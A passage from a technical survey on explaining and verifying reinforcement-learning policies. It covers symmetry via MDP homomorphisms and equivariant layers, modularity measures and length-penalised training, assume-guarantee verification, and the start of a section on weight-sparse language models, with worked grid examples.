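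This freedom is convenient for learning, but it loses information needed for an explanation. The horizontal-first and vertical-first policies are both lifted versions of "closer", so the nine-state model can't distinguish them. The 15-orbit model can express the rule "reduce the larger distance", which determines the move in every cell off the diagonals.

Homomorphisms can also be learned. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues train networks for φ and α_s together with the policy, using a metric that compares one state and action with another state and action:

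d((s, a), (t, b)) = c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + c_T · W(T(· | s, a), T(· | t, b)),

where c_R and c_T are weights for the two terms. This can find approximate symmetries that nobody specified, and it improved the rewards of agents that learn from images. However, the resulting maps are themselves networks that satisfy the two conditions only approximately, so they are neither short nor guaranteed to be right.

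### Building a symmetry into the weights

In the approach of van der Pol and colleagues, the designer specifies the symmetry and the network's structure enforces it. For each symmetry g in the group G, let L_g be its effect on the input and K_g its effect on the output. A function f is equivariant if

f(L_g x) = K_g f(x) for every input x and every g in G.

A function is invariant if its output is the same for x and L_g x. A network that predicts the value of a state should be invariant under the grid's symmetries, while one that chooses moves should be equivariant.

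As a small example, suppose that a layer receives two numbers, the number of cells by which the goal lies to the agent's right and the number by which it lies to the left. At least one of them is always zero. The layer outputs a score for moving right and a score for moving left. Mirroring the grid swaps the two inputs, so it should also swap the two scores. Suppose that the weights are

W = [4 3; 1 2],

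with a semicolon between the rows. An agent in column 2 has the input (3, 0) and gets the scores (12, 3), so it correctly moves right. In column 8 the input is (0, 3) and the scores are (9, 6), so the agent moves right again, away from the goal.

Van der Pol and colleagues repair such a matrix by averaging over the group:

S(W) = (1/|G|) · Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g, summed over all g in G.

The group here has two elements. Doing nothing contributes W itself. The mirror swaps the columns of W and then its rows, which gives [2 1; 3 4]. The average is

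S(W) = [3 2; 2 3].

The scores are now (9, 6) in column 2 and (6, 9) in column 8, so the agent moves towards the goal from both sides. For any four original weights, the average has the form [p q; q p], with two free weights.

They prove that the average is always equivariant, and that averaging doesn't change a matrix that is already equivariant. Averaging can therefore produce any equivariant layer. To build a layer for a larger group, their program applies this averaging to each of many random matrices and extracts a basis from the results. Training then adjusts only the coefficients of the basis matrices. In the example, the basis could be [1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; 1 0], with coefficients 3 and 2.

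A stack of equivariant layers is equivariant too, provided that each layer's output transforms in the way the next layer expects. If P is the effect of a symmetry between layers f₁ and f₂, then

f₂(f₁(L_g x)) = f₂(P f₁(x)) = K_g f₂(f₁(x)).

Functions such as ReLU, which act on each number separately, don't disturb this when the symmetry only reorders the numbers.

Equivariance therefore holds by construction for every input and for whatever coefficients training finds, so establishing it requires no test data or verifier. But equivariance only relates the network's outputs to one another and doesn't determine any of them. Like [3 2; 2 3], the matrix [2 3; 3 2] is equivariant, but an agent using it walks away from the goal from either side.

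### When the guarantee fails for images

For a policy that reads images, the guarantee relates an image to its flipped or rotated copy. This is useful only if the copy shows what the agent would see in the mirrored situation. Van der Pol and colleagues cut the upper and lower margins off the Pong screen and removed two small decorative blocks from the bottom corners of Breakout to make its screen symmetric. A camera image with a shadow on one side is harder to correct, because its mirror image may be one the camera would never take.

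The transformation also has to act exactly on the pixels. A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image onto a pixel position, but a 45-degree turn doesn't, so a program has to interpolate and the equality becomes approximate. Panangaden and colleagues cite earlier findings that true equivariance is hard to achieve in practice.

Finally, every layer up to the action has to be equivariant. In van der Pol and colleagues' Pong experiments, only the image-processing layers were equivariant. Ordinary layers then chose the action, so the agent was not guaranteed to respond to a flipped screen with the opposite move.

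### The 2020 experiments measured learning speed

Van der Pol and colleagues tested networks with built-in symmetry on three main tasks. CartPole has a left-right symmetry. In the second task, an agent chases a prey that occasionally moves on a 7 by 7 grid whose edges wrap around, and the task looks the same after any quarter turn. Pong has an up-down symmetry. The networks with built-in symmetry learned faster than ordinary ones in all three tasks, with 25, 20 and 15 training runs per network respectively. In Pong, they also beat two methods that present transformed copies of the images to an ordinary network. The advantage was much smaller in Breakout.

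These results are historically important because they connected MDP homomorphisms with equivariant deep networks. But they only show how quickly rewards rose during training, and in Pong they cover just the first 15 million frames, when a typical training run takes 50 to 200 million. The experimenters chose the equivariant networks' widths to give them about as many trainable weights as the ordinary networks, so the networks weren't smaller. Nobody measured how much shorter a description of the policy became, or how much less checking it needed.

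### How much a symmetry can save

An orbit can't have more members than the group has symmetries, so a group of size |G| reduces the number of cases by a factor of at most |G|. The table gives the exact reduction for several examples.

| Situation | Configurations | Size of group | Orbits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 grid, left-right mirror | 81 | 2 | 45 | 1.8-fold |
| 9 by 9 grid, both mirrors and a half turn | 81 | 4 | 25 | 3.2-fold |
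| 9 by 9 grid, all symmetries of the square | 81 | 8 | 15 | 5.4-fold |
| Black-and-white image, 28 by 28 pixels, all symmetries of the square | about 10²³⁶ | 8 | about 10²³⁵ | 8-fold |
| Ten interchangeable objects, ten states each | 10¹⁰ | 3,628,800 | 92,378 | 108,000-fold |
| Ten interchangeable objects, 100 states each | 10²⁰ | 3,628,800 | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 million-fold |

A mirror symmetry at best halves the number of cases to check. For the images, using all eight symmetries reduces the 784 bits needed to specify an image by only three, so a check that was infeasible without them remains infeasible.

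Interchangeable objects save far more because there are so many ways to reorder them. If a policy has to deal with ten identical boxes, it doesn't matter which box is in which state, only how many boxes are in each. The number of ways to distribute n objects over k states is

(n + k − 1)! / (n! · (k − 1)!),

which is 92,378 when both numbers are ten. A computer could check this many cases in seconds. The reduction is smaller than the size of the group because swapping two boxes in the same state changes nothing. With 100 states per box such coincidences are rarer and the reduction is larger, but 43 trillion cases remain. At a million cases per second, checking them would take more than a year.

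Some symmetry groups are infinite. If a robot has to reach a target on an open floor and its heading doesn't matter, every rotation around the target is a symmetry, and only the distance to the target counts. A verifier that divided each of the robot's two coordinates into 1,000 intervals would have to check a million boxes, but 1,000 intervals of distance would cover the same floor. A single piece of furniture would usually break this symmetry. Panangaden and colleagues show how to collapse an MDP with continuous symmetries like this one.

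### When one state per orbit is enough

Model checkers used symmetry long before anyone applied it to neural policies. *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries for Symbolic Model Checking* (2010) gives the conditions for treating each orbit as a single state. Every symmetry in the group must preserve the model's transitions, state labels and set of starting states, as well as the property being checked.

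For a policy, the relevant transitions are those of the induced Markov chain. They are symmetric if both the environment and the network are. Writing gs and ga for the transformed state and action, we have

P(gs′ | gs) = Σ π(ga | gs) · T(gs′ | gs, ga) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s),

where the sums run over all actions a. An equivariant network alone isn't enough. If we put a pane of glass between cells (3, 3) and (4, 3), the environment loses all its symmetries except the trivial one, and a check at (7, 3) no longer tells us what happens at (3, 3).

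The property can also reduce the group of usable symmetries. Suppose an agent starts to the left of the goal's column and must never move to the right of that column. Only two of the eight symmetries, the identity and the reflection across the middle row, preserve this requirement, so the saving is at most twofold even if the network and grid are perfectly symmetric.

Symmetry is hard to exploit in an existing network without equivariant layers because someone must first show that the network is symmetric. The grid network also takes the picture as input, so comparing its outputs in all mirrored situations takes one run for each of the 810 combinations of cell and picture, as many as checking the policy directly. Knowing the weights can help, as in Wu and colleagues' proofs about networks that had learned a symmetry.

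The owner could instead run the network on every transformed copy of the input, undo the transformation of each output and average the results. Van der Pol and colleagues used this as one of their comparison methods in Pong, where it takes two runs per decision. With ten interchangeable objects, it would take 3.6 million runs. The averaged policy is exactly equivariant, but it is a new policy that may act differently from the original.

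Symmetry reduction works especially well for programs that run many identical processes at once. The full model grows exponentially with the number of processes, but *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) notes that a tool can compute the reduced model directly from the program, without building the full one. *Chiefly Symmetric* (2012) applies the idea to a spinlock, a mechanism that makes processes wait until a shared resource is free. The method singles out one process and treats the others as interchangeable. This allowed some models to be analysed with 10,000 or more processes, compared with only four or five without the reduction.

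Singling out one member lets a checker examine properties specific to that member. With ten boxes of ten states each, this leaves 10 · 48,620 = 486,200 cases, about five times as many as when all ten boxes are interchangeable.

### Finding the symmetries

All of this assumes that someone knows the symmetries. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran note in *Efficiently Exploiting Symmetries in Real Time Dynamic Programming* that existing minimisation methods don't exploit symmetries well. In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, they prove that finding an MDP's symmetries is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, but standard solvers do well on average, and the proof shows how to use them on an MDP.

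Games have a similar problem. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves that deciding whether a game has a nontrivial symmetry is as hard as deciding whether a graph has one, even when the game is two-player and zero-sum.

These solvers need an explicit description of the task, such as a full table of its transitions, and nobody has one for a task with camera images. In practice, a designer usually specifies an obvious symmetry, such as the mirror symmetry of a robot's body, and less obvious ones go unused.

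### Forced randomisation and the symmetries of the policy

On the grid's diagonals, symmetry prevents the network from deterministically choosing a direction. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through cell (3, 3) leaves that cell in place but swaps the moves right and up. An equivariant policy must therefore give both moves the same probability there. Its only deterministic option is to stay, and then it never reaches the goal. The same is true of all 16 diagonal cells other than the goal.

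This is an instance of Curie's principle. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2026) states that for any equivariant function, a symmetry that leaves the input unchanged must also leave the output unchanged. More training can't help, because the principle holds for all weights.

Many programs take the action with the highest score. On the diagonal the two best scores are exactly equal, so the choice depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first action in the list. The agent is then deterministic but no longer fully equivariant, and a complete explanation has to include the rule. If rounding errors make the computed scores slightly unequal, the move depends on those errors instead, and the explanation has to cover the computer's arithmetic as well.

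A symmetric task can also have good policies that aren't symmetric. The example policy moves right from both (2, 3) and (3, 2), but the reflection that swaps these cells turns right into up. The policy respects only the four of the eight symmetries that don't swap rows with columns, so its behaviour has 25 orbits instead of 15. A network with all eight symmetries built in can't represent this policy. Such a network could instead learn to reduce the larger distance first and toss a coin when the distances are equal, which is just as fast and easy to state. For an existing network, though, only the symmetries it respects can shorten the explanation.

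### Networks with more symmetry than intended

A network can also have symmetries that its designer didn't want. *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein, 2026) gives an example with two arrows in a plane. The network should treat rotated copies of the arrows alike, so it receives only their lengths and dot product, which rotations don't change. But reflections don't change them either. If one arrow were a robot's heading and the other the direction to its target, the robot would steer the same way whether the target was 30 degrees to the left or 30 degrees to the right.

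When Hume and colleagues trained such a network on a function that changes sign under reflection, its output was correct on half of the plane and had the wrong sign on the other half. They fixed this by adding an input that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection, in this case u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ for arrows u and v.

They describe three causes of unwanted symmetry:

- The functions from which the network is built all share an extra symmetry, as dot products do.
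- One operation discards a distinction. For example, a method for analysing heart signals squares its input, so it can't tell a signal from the same signal upside down, although raised and lowered segments have different medical meanings.
- The designer assigns the wrong transformation to a quantity. For example, the direction in which a fluid swirls reverses in a mirror, but some networks treat it like pressure, which doesn't.

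Adding suitable inputs improved results in all nine case studies. In one that forecasts carbon dioxide levels, accuracy rose by 23.6 percentage points.

They also calculate the exact symmetries of a family of networks that includes convolutional ones, in which the same small filter slides over the whole input. Suppose that 12 sensors form a ring and the filter combines each sensor with its neighbour. The network then has the 12 intended symmetries, one for each rotation of the ring. If the filter instead combines each sensor with the one two places along, the even and odd sensors never interact. We can then rotate each set of six independently and swap the two sets, which gives 6² · 2 = 72 symmetries. In general, finding all the symmetries of a network is at least as hard as graph isomorphism.

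Lin and colleagues study a related problem with symmetric inputs. Suppose a network encodes a flat square of four points around a central one. The square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no equivariant network can distinguish orientations a quarter turn apart. But if the network's internal features capture only coarse angular detail, it can't distinguish any rotations of the square within its plane, and with some features it loses the square's orientation completely. Lin and colleagues prove that the type of features sets a lower limit on this loss, and they give an algorithm to compute the limit before training. With suitable features, most equivariant functions lose nothing beyond what Curie's principle requires.

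Extra symmetry makes a policy's behaviour easier to describe, since it leaves fewer orbits. The robot that can't distinguish left from right has a very short description, but it misses half its targets. A proof that a network has the intended symmetries doesn't rule out such defects, because the network may also have unintended ones.

### Broken symmetry

Real tasks are rarely exactly symmetric. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, bound the effect of treating such a task as if it were. They construct a symmetric version of the task by averaging its rewards and transitions over the group. For each state and action, let ε_R be the difference between the real and averaged rewards, and ε_P the total variation distance between the real and averaged transitions. With V_max as the largest possible value, the error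 in one step is at most

δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γV_max · ε_P(s, a),

and the optimal action values of the two tasks differ by at most

(largest δ) / (1 − γ).

The pane of glass in the grid shows how loose this bound can be. The glass blocks the move right from (3, 3) but not the seven moves related to it by symmetry, so in the averaged task each of the eight moves fails with probability 1/8. For the blocked move, ε_P is 7/8. With γ = 0.9 and V_max = 10, δ is 15.75 and the bound is 157.5, although no two values can differ by more than 10. Solving both tasks shows that the largest actual difference is about 0.65.

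Averaging also spreads the error. The glass changes two moves, one from each side, but the averaged task is wrong for all 16 moves in their two orbits. In larger tasks the error can spread further, because the value of each state depends on the values of its successors. Chang and colleagues show this in a grid with obstacles, where an equivariant agent learned poor moves.

Their remedy is to use an equivariant policy only where the symmetry holds and an unconstrained one elsewhere:

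1. Train two networks to predict what happens next, one equivariant and one unconstrained.
2. Flag the states and actions for which the two predictions disagree unusually strongly.
3. Train a gate, another network, to recognise the flagged cases.
4. Let the unconstrained policy act in states where the gate opens, and the equivariant policy act in the rest.

If λ(s, a) is 1 where the gate is open and 0 where it is closed, the bound becomes the largest value of (1 − λ)δ, divided by 1 − γ. The bound is zero for a perfect gate. The trained gate has no such guarantee, because its training labels depend on how each disagreement compares with the others and on a threshold the experimenters choose.

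They tested the method on a 15 by 15 grid with up to 40 obstacles that the agent couldn't see. Without obstacles, the gated agent matched a fully equivariant agent. As the number of obstacles increased, the fully equivariant agent's performance fell fastest, while the gated agent's stayed high and was the best of all the methods.

The results on simulated robots were more mixed. The gated agent was clearly the best at making a four-legged robot run. It also learned fastest on a hopping robot, but an ordinary agent's final score was slightly higher. Full equivariance gave the best final result on a swimming robot with almost perfect symmetry. But fully equivariant training became unstable or collapsed when a robot arm had to reach both a position and an orientation. The gated agent did best on that task by relying more on its unconstrained network. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the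 method offers little benefit over ordinary training if something like gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere.

### What the gate costs an explanation

The gate helps the agent learn, but it can remove the reduction in checking that symmetry provides. A state in the 15 by 15 grid consists of the agent's position and the goal's, so there are 225² = 50,625 states. With the four rotations as symmetries, a checker would need to run a fully equivariant policy on only 12,657 of them. But the gate is an ordinary network, so it may open in one state of an orbit and stay closed in another. To find out where it opens, the checker may have to run it on up to 50,625 states, as many as for checking an ordinary policy directly, and still has to examine the two policies.

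Even after training, the program also chooses at random which policy acts, using the probability that the gate outputs. Unless that probability is exactly 0, the unconstrained policy may act in any state. A verifier that has to rule out an action completely would therefore need to check the unconstrained policy in every state.

A different gate would avoid much of this work. In the grid with the glass, a fixed rule could list the two orbits that the glass affects, which contain 12 cells. A checker would then examine those 12 cells and one cell from each of the other 13 orbits, 25 cells instead of 81. The explanation would be the symmetric rule plus a short list of exceptions. This works only if the exceptions are few and someone can list them. But Chang and colleagues train a gate because the agent doesn't know in advance where the symmetry fails.

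## Modular policy networks

A modular description, unlike merging states or using symmetry, splits the policy into parts that each depend on only some of the input. The grid's one-sentence rule does this with columns and rows.

### Splitting the grid policy

The horizontal part depends only on the column. It proposes a move right in columns 1 to 4, a move left in columns 6 to 9, and no move in column 5. The vertical part works the same way with rows. A priority rule combines them by choosing the horizontal move if there is one, the vertical move if there is not, and staying put if neither part proposes a move. Each part is a table with nine entries, so 18 entries in total, plus the rule, replace a table with 81.

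Splitting a policy's table into separate parts saves more entries as the number of parts grows, because a joint table needs an entry for every combination of inputs. In a grid with ten dimensions and nine positions along each, ten separate tables would need 90 entries in total, whereas a joint table would need 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The rule that combines the parts also has to be short. Ten parts with three possible proposals each can produce 59,049 combinations, so a fixed order of priority is much shorter than a table of combinations.

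Splitting the policy saves fewer table entries when the parts interact. With the pane of glass between (3, 3) and (4, 3), the horizontal part must not propose a move right from column 3 if the agent is in row 3. Giving it one yes-or-no input, whether the agent is in row 3, doubles its table to 18 entries. If every row required different horizontal moves, the table would need all 81 entries, and splitting the policy would save nothing. Moving obstacles cause the same problem, because a step to the right is dangerous only if the obstacle in that column is also in the agent's row.

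Checking the connections in a trained network can show that its parts are separate. Suppose no chain of nonzero weights leads to the scores for left and right from the row or the picture, none leads to the scores for up and down from the column or the picture, and the score for staying is constant. Running the network nine times, once in each cell of a diagonal, would then give every score for all 810 inputs. One small weight from the picture would invalidate this argument unless someone bounded its effect.

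### Measuring modularity

A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if each part performs a different function, so that disabling one part impairs one ability and leaves the others intact.

A small example network has two input neurons, two hidden neurons and two output neurons. The inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, and every neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs. The horizontal module contains one neuron from each layer, and the vertical module contains the other three. Each module has two internal connections of strength 2. Each hidden neuron also has one connection of strength 1 to the other module's output neuron.

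The modularity score Q compares the connections inside the modules with what chance would produce:

Q = Σ [ W/m − (K/2m)² ], summed over the modules.

Here W is the total strength of the connections inside a module, and m is the total for the whole network. K is the sum of the connection strengths at each of the module's neurons, so it counts internal connections twice. The squared term is the share of the network's connection strength we would expect inside the module if we rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's total strength. In the example, m is 10 and each module has W = 4 and K = 10, so Q is 2 · (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. With two equal modules, Q can't exceed 0.5.

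Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, also measure isolation, the average over modules of

W / (W + E),

where E is the total strength of the connections between a module and the rest of the network. Here it is 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67.

| Six-neuron network | Q | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No connections between modules | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two weak connections between modules | 0.3 | 0.67 |
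| Sums and differences | 0 | 0.33 |

In the last network, one hidden neuron computes the sum of the two distances, h + v, and the other computes the difference, h − v. The first output is half the sum of these two neurons' values, which is h, and the second is half the difference, which is v. Each output is still a function of only one input, but the two functions share both hidden neurons. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and disabling either hidden neuron corrupts both outputs.

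Trained networks can work this way too. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 short tasks from cognitive science. For two unrelated tasks, they tested whether disabling one part of the network impaired only the first task and disabling another impaired only the second. In networks with tanh neurons, a common type, groups of neurons scored 0.00 on this test. Parts found after a rotation, which mixes activations much as the sums and differences do, scored 0.37, and those found with a more flexible linear map scored 0.47. An explanation that uses such parts has to include the rotation or map that defines them.

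The opposite case, structure without separate functions, is also common. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two densely connected modules and gave each an image of a different digit. The right answer depended on both digits, but in principle the modules had to exchange only whether their digits were odd or even. If a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exists, then

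Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

With 10% of the possible connections between modules present, the modularity measure Q is 0.41. Even when Q was above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits. In an earlier version of the paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), two of three measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which requires fewer than 1% of those connections. A task with separate parts doesn't guarantee specialisation either. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks that had to remember two independent things mixed them together unless training reduced the mutual information between the two groups of neurons.

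Maximising Q can also pick out the wrong modules in layered networks. For example, suppose a network consists of two unconnected chains of six neurons, with every connection equally strong. Treating each chain as a module gives Q = 0.5, but cutting both chains in half gives 0.55, so an algorithm that maximises Q would cut them. Soligo and colleagues explain that Q is calculated as if any two neurons could be connected, whereas layered networks connect only adjacent layers. Their own algorithm starts with groups found using Q and merges neighbouring ones as long as this increases the sum of isolation and a score for how well the groups match neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

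### Penalising long connections

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reported that trained networks often divide into clusters more clearly than random ones, and that networks can be trained to be more modular with little loss of accuracy.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took their inspiration from the brain, where long connections cost energy and space. They gave each neuron a position in a plane and added a penalty to the training loss:

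λ · Σ d·|w|, summed over all connections,

where d is a connection's length, |w| its strength, and λ the weight of the penalty. (They penalised the neurons' constant terms in a similar way.) An ordinary sparsity penalty costs the same wherever a connection leads. When length matters, it is cheaper for neurons that work together to be close to one another.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave a useful neuron stuck far from the neurons it connects to. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm therefore checks the neurons with the strongest connections. It swaps each with another neuron in the same layer if that reduces the penalty, choosing the swap that reduces it most. Neurons keep their connections when they move, so the network's outputs don't change.

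A network trained on two formulas that used different inputs split into two unconnected parts. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three visible modules, but their functions weren't separate. They worked by something like a vote, and removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. To explain this network, we would have to describe what each module computes and how the votes combine.

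### Modules in three small policies

Soligo and colleagues applied the length penalty to policies. Their agents learned three tasks:

- Dynamic Obstacles: reach a goal on a 4 by 4 grid without hitting any of three moving obstacles.
- 3D Dynamic Obstacles: do the same on a 3 by 3 by 2 grid.
- Go to Key: reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 by 4 grid.

The input is a list of coordinates relative to the agent, plus the identity of the target key in the third task. Each policy network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate.

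They replaced |w| in the penalty with a logarithm, so that one strong connection is penalized less than two weak ones with the same total strength. After the main phase of training, they removed all weights below 1% of the largest in their layer and continued training the rest without the penalty.

As the penalty increased, a separate module emerged for each direction of movement. The swaps also moved the horizontal coordinates next to the left and right actions. The table shows the cost at the point where the modules appeared.

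| Task | Fall in return | Fall in number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Obstacles | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| 3D Dynamic Obstacles | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to Key | 0.8% | 89% |

The obstacle tasks probably suffered more because their parts interact. A module that receives only horizontal distances can detect that an obstacle is one column to the right, but not whether it is in the agent's row. With stronger penalties, the modules in these tasks separated completely and the networks relied less on the obstacles' positions, until they used only the goal's position. Such a policy is easy to describe because it ignores the obstacles. In Go to Key, both modules used the target key's identity at every penalty strength.

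To test what the modules do, Soligo and colleagues disabled them by setting all their parameters to −50, or negated them by reversing every sign. They then ran each altered network for 10,000 episodes. These are the results for a strongly penalised Go to Key network:

| Change | Moves up or down | Moves left or right | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 0.94 |
| Vertical module disabled | 2% | 98% | 0.35 |
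| Horizontal module disabled | 97% | 3% | 0.39 |
| Vertical module negated | 99% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Horizontal module negated | 1% | 99% | 0.08 |

Disabling a module nearly eliminates moves in one direction, which is good evidence that the module controls them. Negating the module makes the agent move the wrong way. The separation is weaker in a network trained with a lighter penalty, where disabling the horizontal module only reduces left and right moves from 50% to 28%.

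In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module didn't increase the share of actions that ended in failure. Soligo and colleagues conclude that the other modules can still make decisions. However, in one 3D network, disabling the module for forward and backward moves raised the share of unsuccessful episodes from 23% to 60%. Failures per action fell because episodes became longer, from under three steps on average to about 25.

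Soligo and colleagues also trained a policy for Pong. Since the paddle moves along only one axis, the network formed a single module, and 37 parameters were enough for a perfect score, compared with 435 without the penalty. So few connections remained that they could find a flaw without dividing the network into modules. The policy relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. This opponent always follows the ball, so its position reveals the ball's height, but the agent could fail against an opponent that plays differently. When they removed this input and retrained, the new policies could still win every game.

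### From a module's label to its outputs

We cannot tell from the label "controls horizontal movement" which action a module will favour. A module that moves the agent towards the key and one that moves it away would both get this label if we only counted how often the agent moved left or right. Negation and success rates help to tell them apart, but these are averages over episodes, so the table of interventions would look the same if the horizontal module made a mistake in one rare arrangement of keys. Setting parameters to −50 also produces activations that the network would never have in normal use, and Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activations directly may work better.

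Soligo and colleagues' smallest networks could be described completely. In Dynamic Obstacles, the agent, the goal and the three obstacles can each be in any of four columns and four rows. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 horizontal arrangements and as many vertical ones, but over a million combinations of the two. If the modules share no connections, running each one on its 1,024 arrangements would give every score the network can produce. Soligo and colleagues mention that modules could be verified in isolation, but they didn't do this.

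Even built-in modules may play little part in a network's behaviour. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies for CartPole with a controller, two intermediate modules and two action modules. Training for modularity made the networks' structure easier to compress. But when the experimenters cut the direct connections from the controller to the action modules, returns fell to between 10 and 32, about the same as for random play (22.8). The intermediate modules couldn't perform the task on their own, so a description of them would have missed the direct connections that the policy depended on.

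### Larger networks

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the clusters in ordinary pre-trained models are highly interconnected. They added a loss term that rewards separate clusters, and the resulting networks learned smaller circuits that didn't overlap.

In language models, modules can form without any such term, but not always where people expect them. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) compared the average activity of each of 939,008 neurons across four groups of school and university subjects, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No neuron had more than 60% of its activity on one group, although a simple classifier could identify the group from the models' activations over 85% of the time.

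Armstrong and colleagues got a different result when they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, with about 1% of neurons passing the 60% threshold. In the largest model, switching off the 2% of neurons most selective for Chinese raised prediction error by 8.58 nats (a logarithmic unit) on Chinese text and by only 0.013 on English. They think modules form only where the training data already consist of different tokens, as with different languages.

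Switching off the neurons selective for code also lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems in English by 16 to 24 percentage points. Testing them only on code and the three languages would have missed this second function.

Designers can also encourage modules in very large models. A mixture-of-experts language model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Normally the model selects experts for each token independently, so even a narrow task uses most of them. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in which all tokens of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Groups of experts then specialised in topics such as mathematics or code.

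Wang and colleagues' full model performed about as well as a standard one. When they kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject, its accuracy fell by about one percentage point, while the standard model's fell by ten. With an eighth of the experts, the drops were about three points and 15. This is strong evidence of functional modularity, but an eighth of the experts is still 16 networks in every layer, and we can't predict what they will output for a given problem just from knowing which ones handle mathematics.

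### Checking the parts separately

A verifier can check the interacting parts of a system one at a time by making their interaction explicit. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) describes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. The verifier checks each guarantee, then checks that the other components satisfy the assumption it depends on.

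In the grid, assuming that every move inside the walls succeeds, the horizontal part can guarantee that the agent reaches column 5 within four steps, and the vertical part can guarantee that it then reaches the goal within four more. Together with the priority rule, these guarantees prove that the agent reaches the goal within eight steps from anywhere. The pane of glass breaks the assumption at (3, 3), so the verifier knows which part of the proof to repair.

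Delgrange and colleagues faced this problem when they combined policies for crossing separate rooms, because the planner's choices affect how the agent enters each room. They trained only four policies, one for each exit direction, and reused them in every room. Their error bound accounts for entries that differ from those in training. It includes the largest ratio between the probabilities of entering at a given state in training and under the planner, raised to the power of the number of states. If the planner made one entry state twice as likely in a room with 100 states, the bound would be multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰.

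Even with no such mismatch, the bound is uninformative. The estimated transition losses range from 0.48 to 0.78, so with γ = 0.99 the bound on the error in a success probability is at least 48. The measured results were also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. With nine rooms and three lives, the agent reached its target in 70% of runs, but its discounted success was 0.01, compared with the 0.43 predicted by the abstract model. With 49 rooms, more moving opponents and seven lives, the agent succeeded in about 3% of runs.

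Proofs are possible when the assumptions cover every case instead of an average. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the work into two statements:

- The network has property ψ.
- Any controller with property ψ keeps the whole system safe.

A solver for neural networks checks the first statement, and a person proves the second with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. In their main example, a car must stay on a straight road in a changing crosswind. Its network receives the current and previous sensor readings of its position, x₀ and x₁, and outputs a change in velocity. Property ψ requires that, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the output differs from

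x₁ − 2x₀

by less than 1.25. This formula equals −x₀ − (x₀ − x₁), so the car corrects for its distance from the middle of the road and for its latest drift. If the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car stays on the road forever.

The tools in Tian and colleagues' comparison covered only a limited number of steps, whereas this proof has no time limit. Daggitt and colleagues also proved the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. Another advantage is that the second statement doesn't mention a particular network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an owner who replaces a learned component may not have to verify the whole system again if the new component meets the same requirements.

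In these proofs, the neural part is a whole network with known inputs and outputs. To treat a module inside a policy network the same way, someone would have to state what it receives from the other modules and what it must output in response. This description would have to be as precise as the formula for the car, because a solver can't check a label such as "controls horizontal movement".

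## Weight-sparse networks and explanations of their parts

Soligo and colleagues could inspect their 37-parameter Pong policy one connection at a time, without dividing it into modules. Weight-sparse training is intended to let researchers inspect language models in the same way, by setting most of the models' weights to exactly zero.

### A language model as a policy

A language model is a policy. The state is the text so far, an action is a choice of next token, and the network gives every possible token a probability. While the model writes without interruption, the environment only appends the chosen token to the text, so almost all the difficulty of explaining the model's behaviour lies in the network.

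Merging states helps little with a language model. Two texts can share an abstract state without any loss only if the model gives the same probabilities to every continuation of both, which is unlikely to hold exactly for any two different texts. Researchers have instead tried to explain the network's parts: its neurons, its weights, and the small groups of them that perform a particular task.

### Keeping only the largest weights

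Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights kept over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough to keep.

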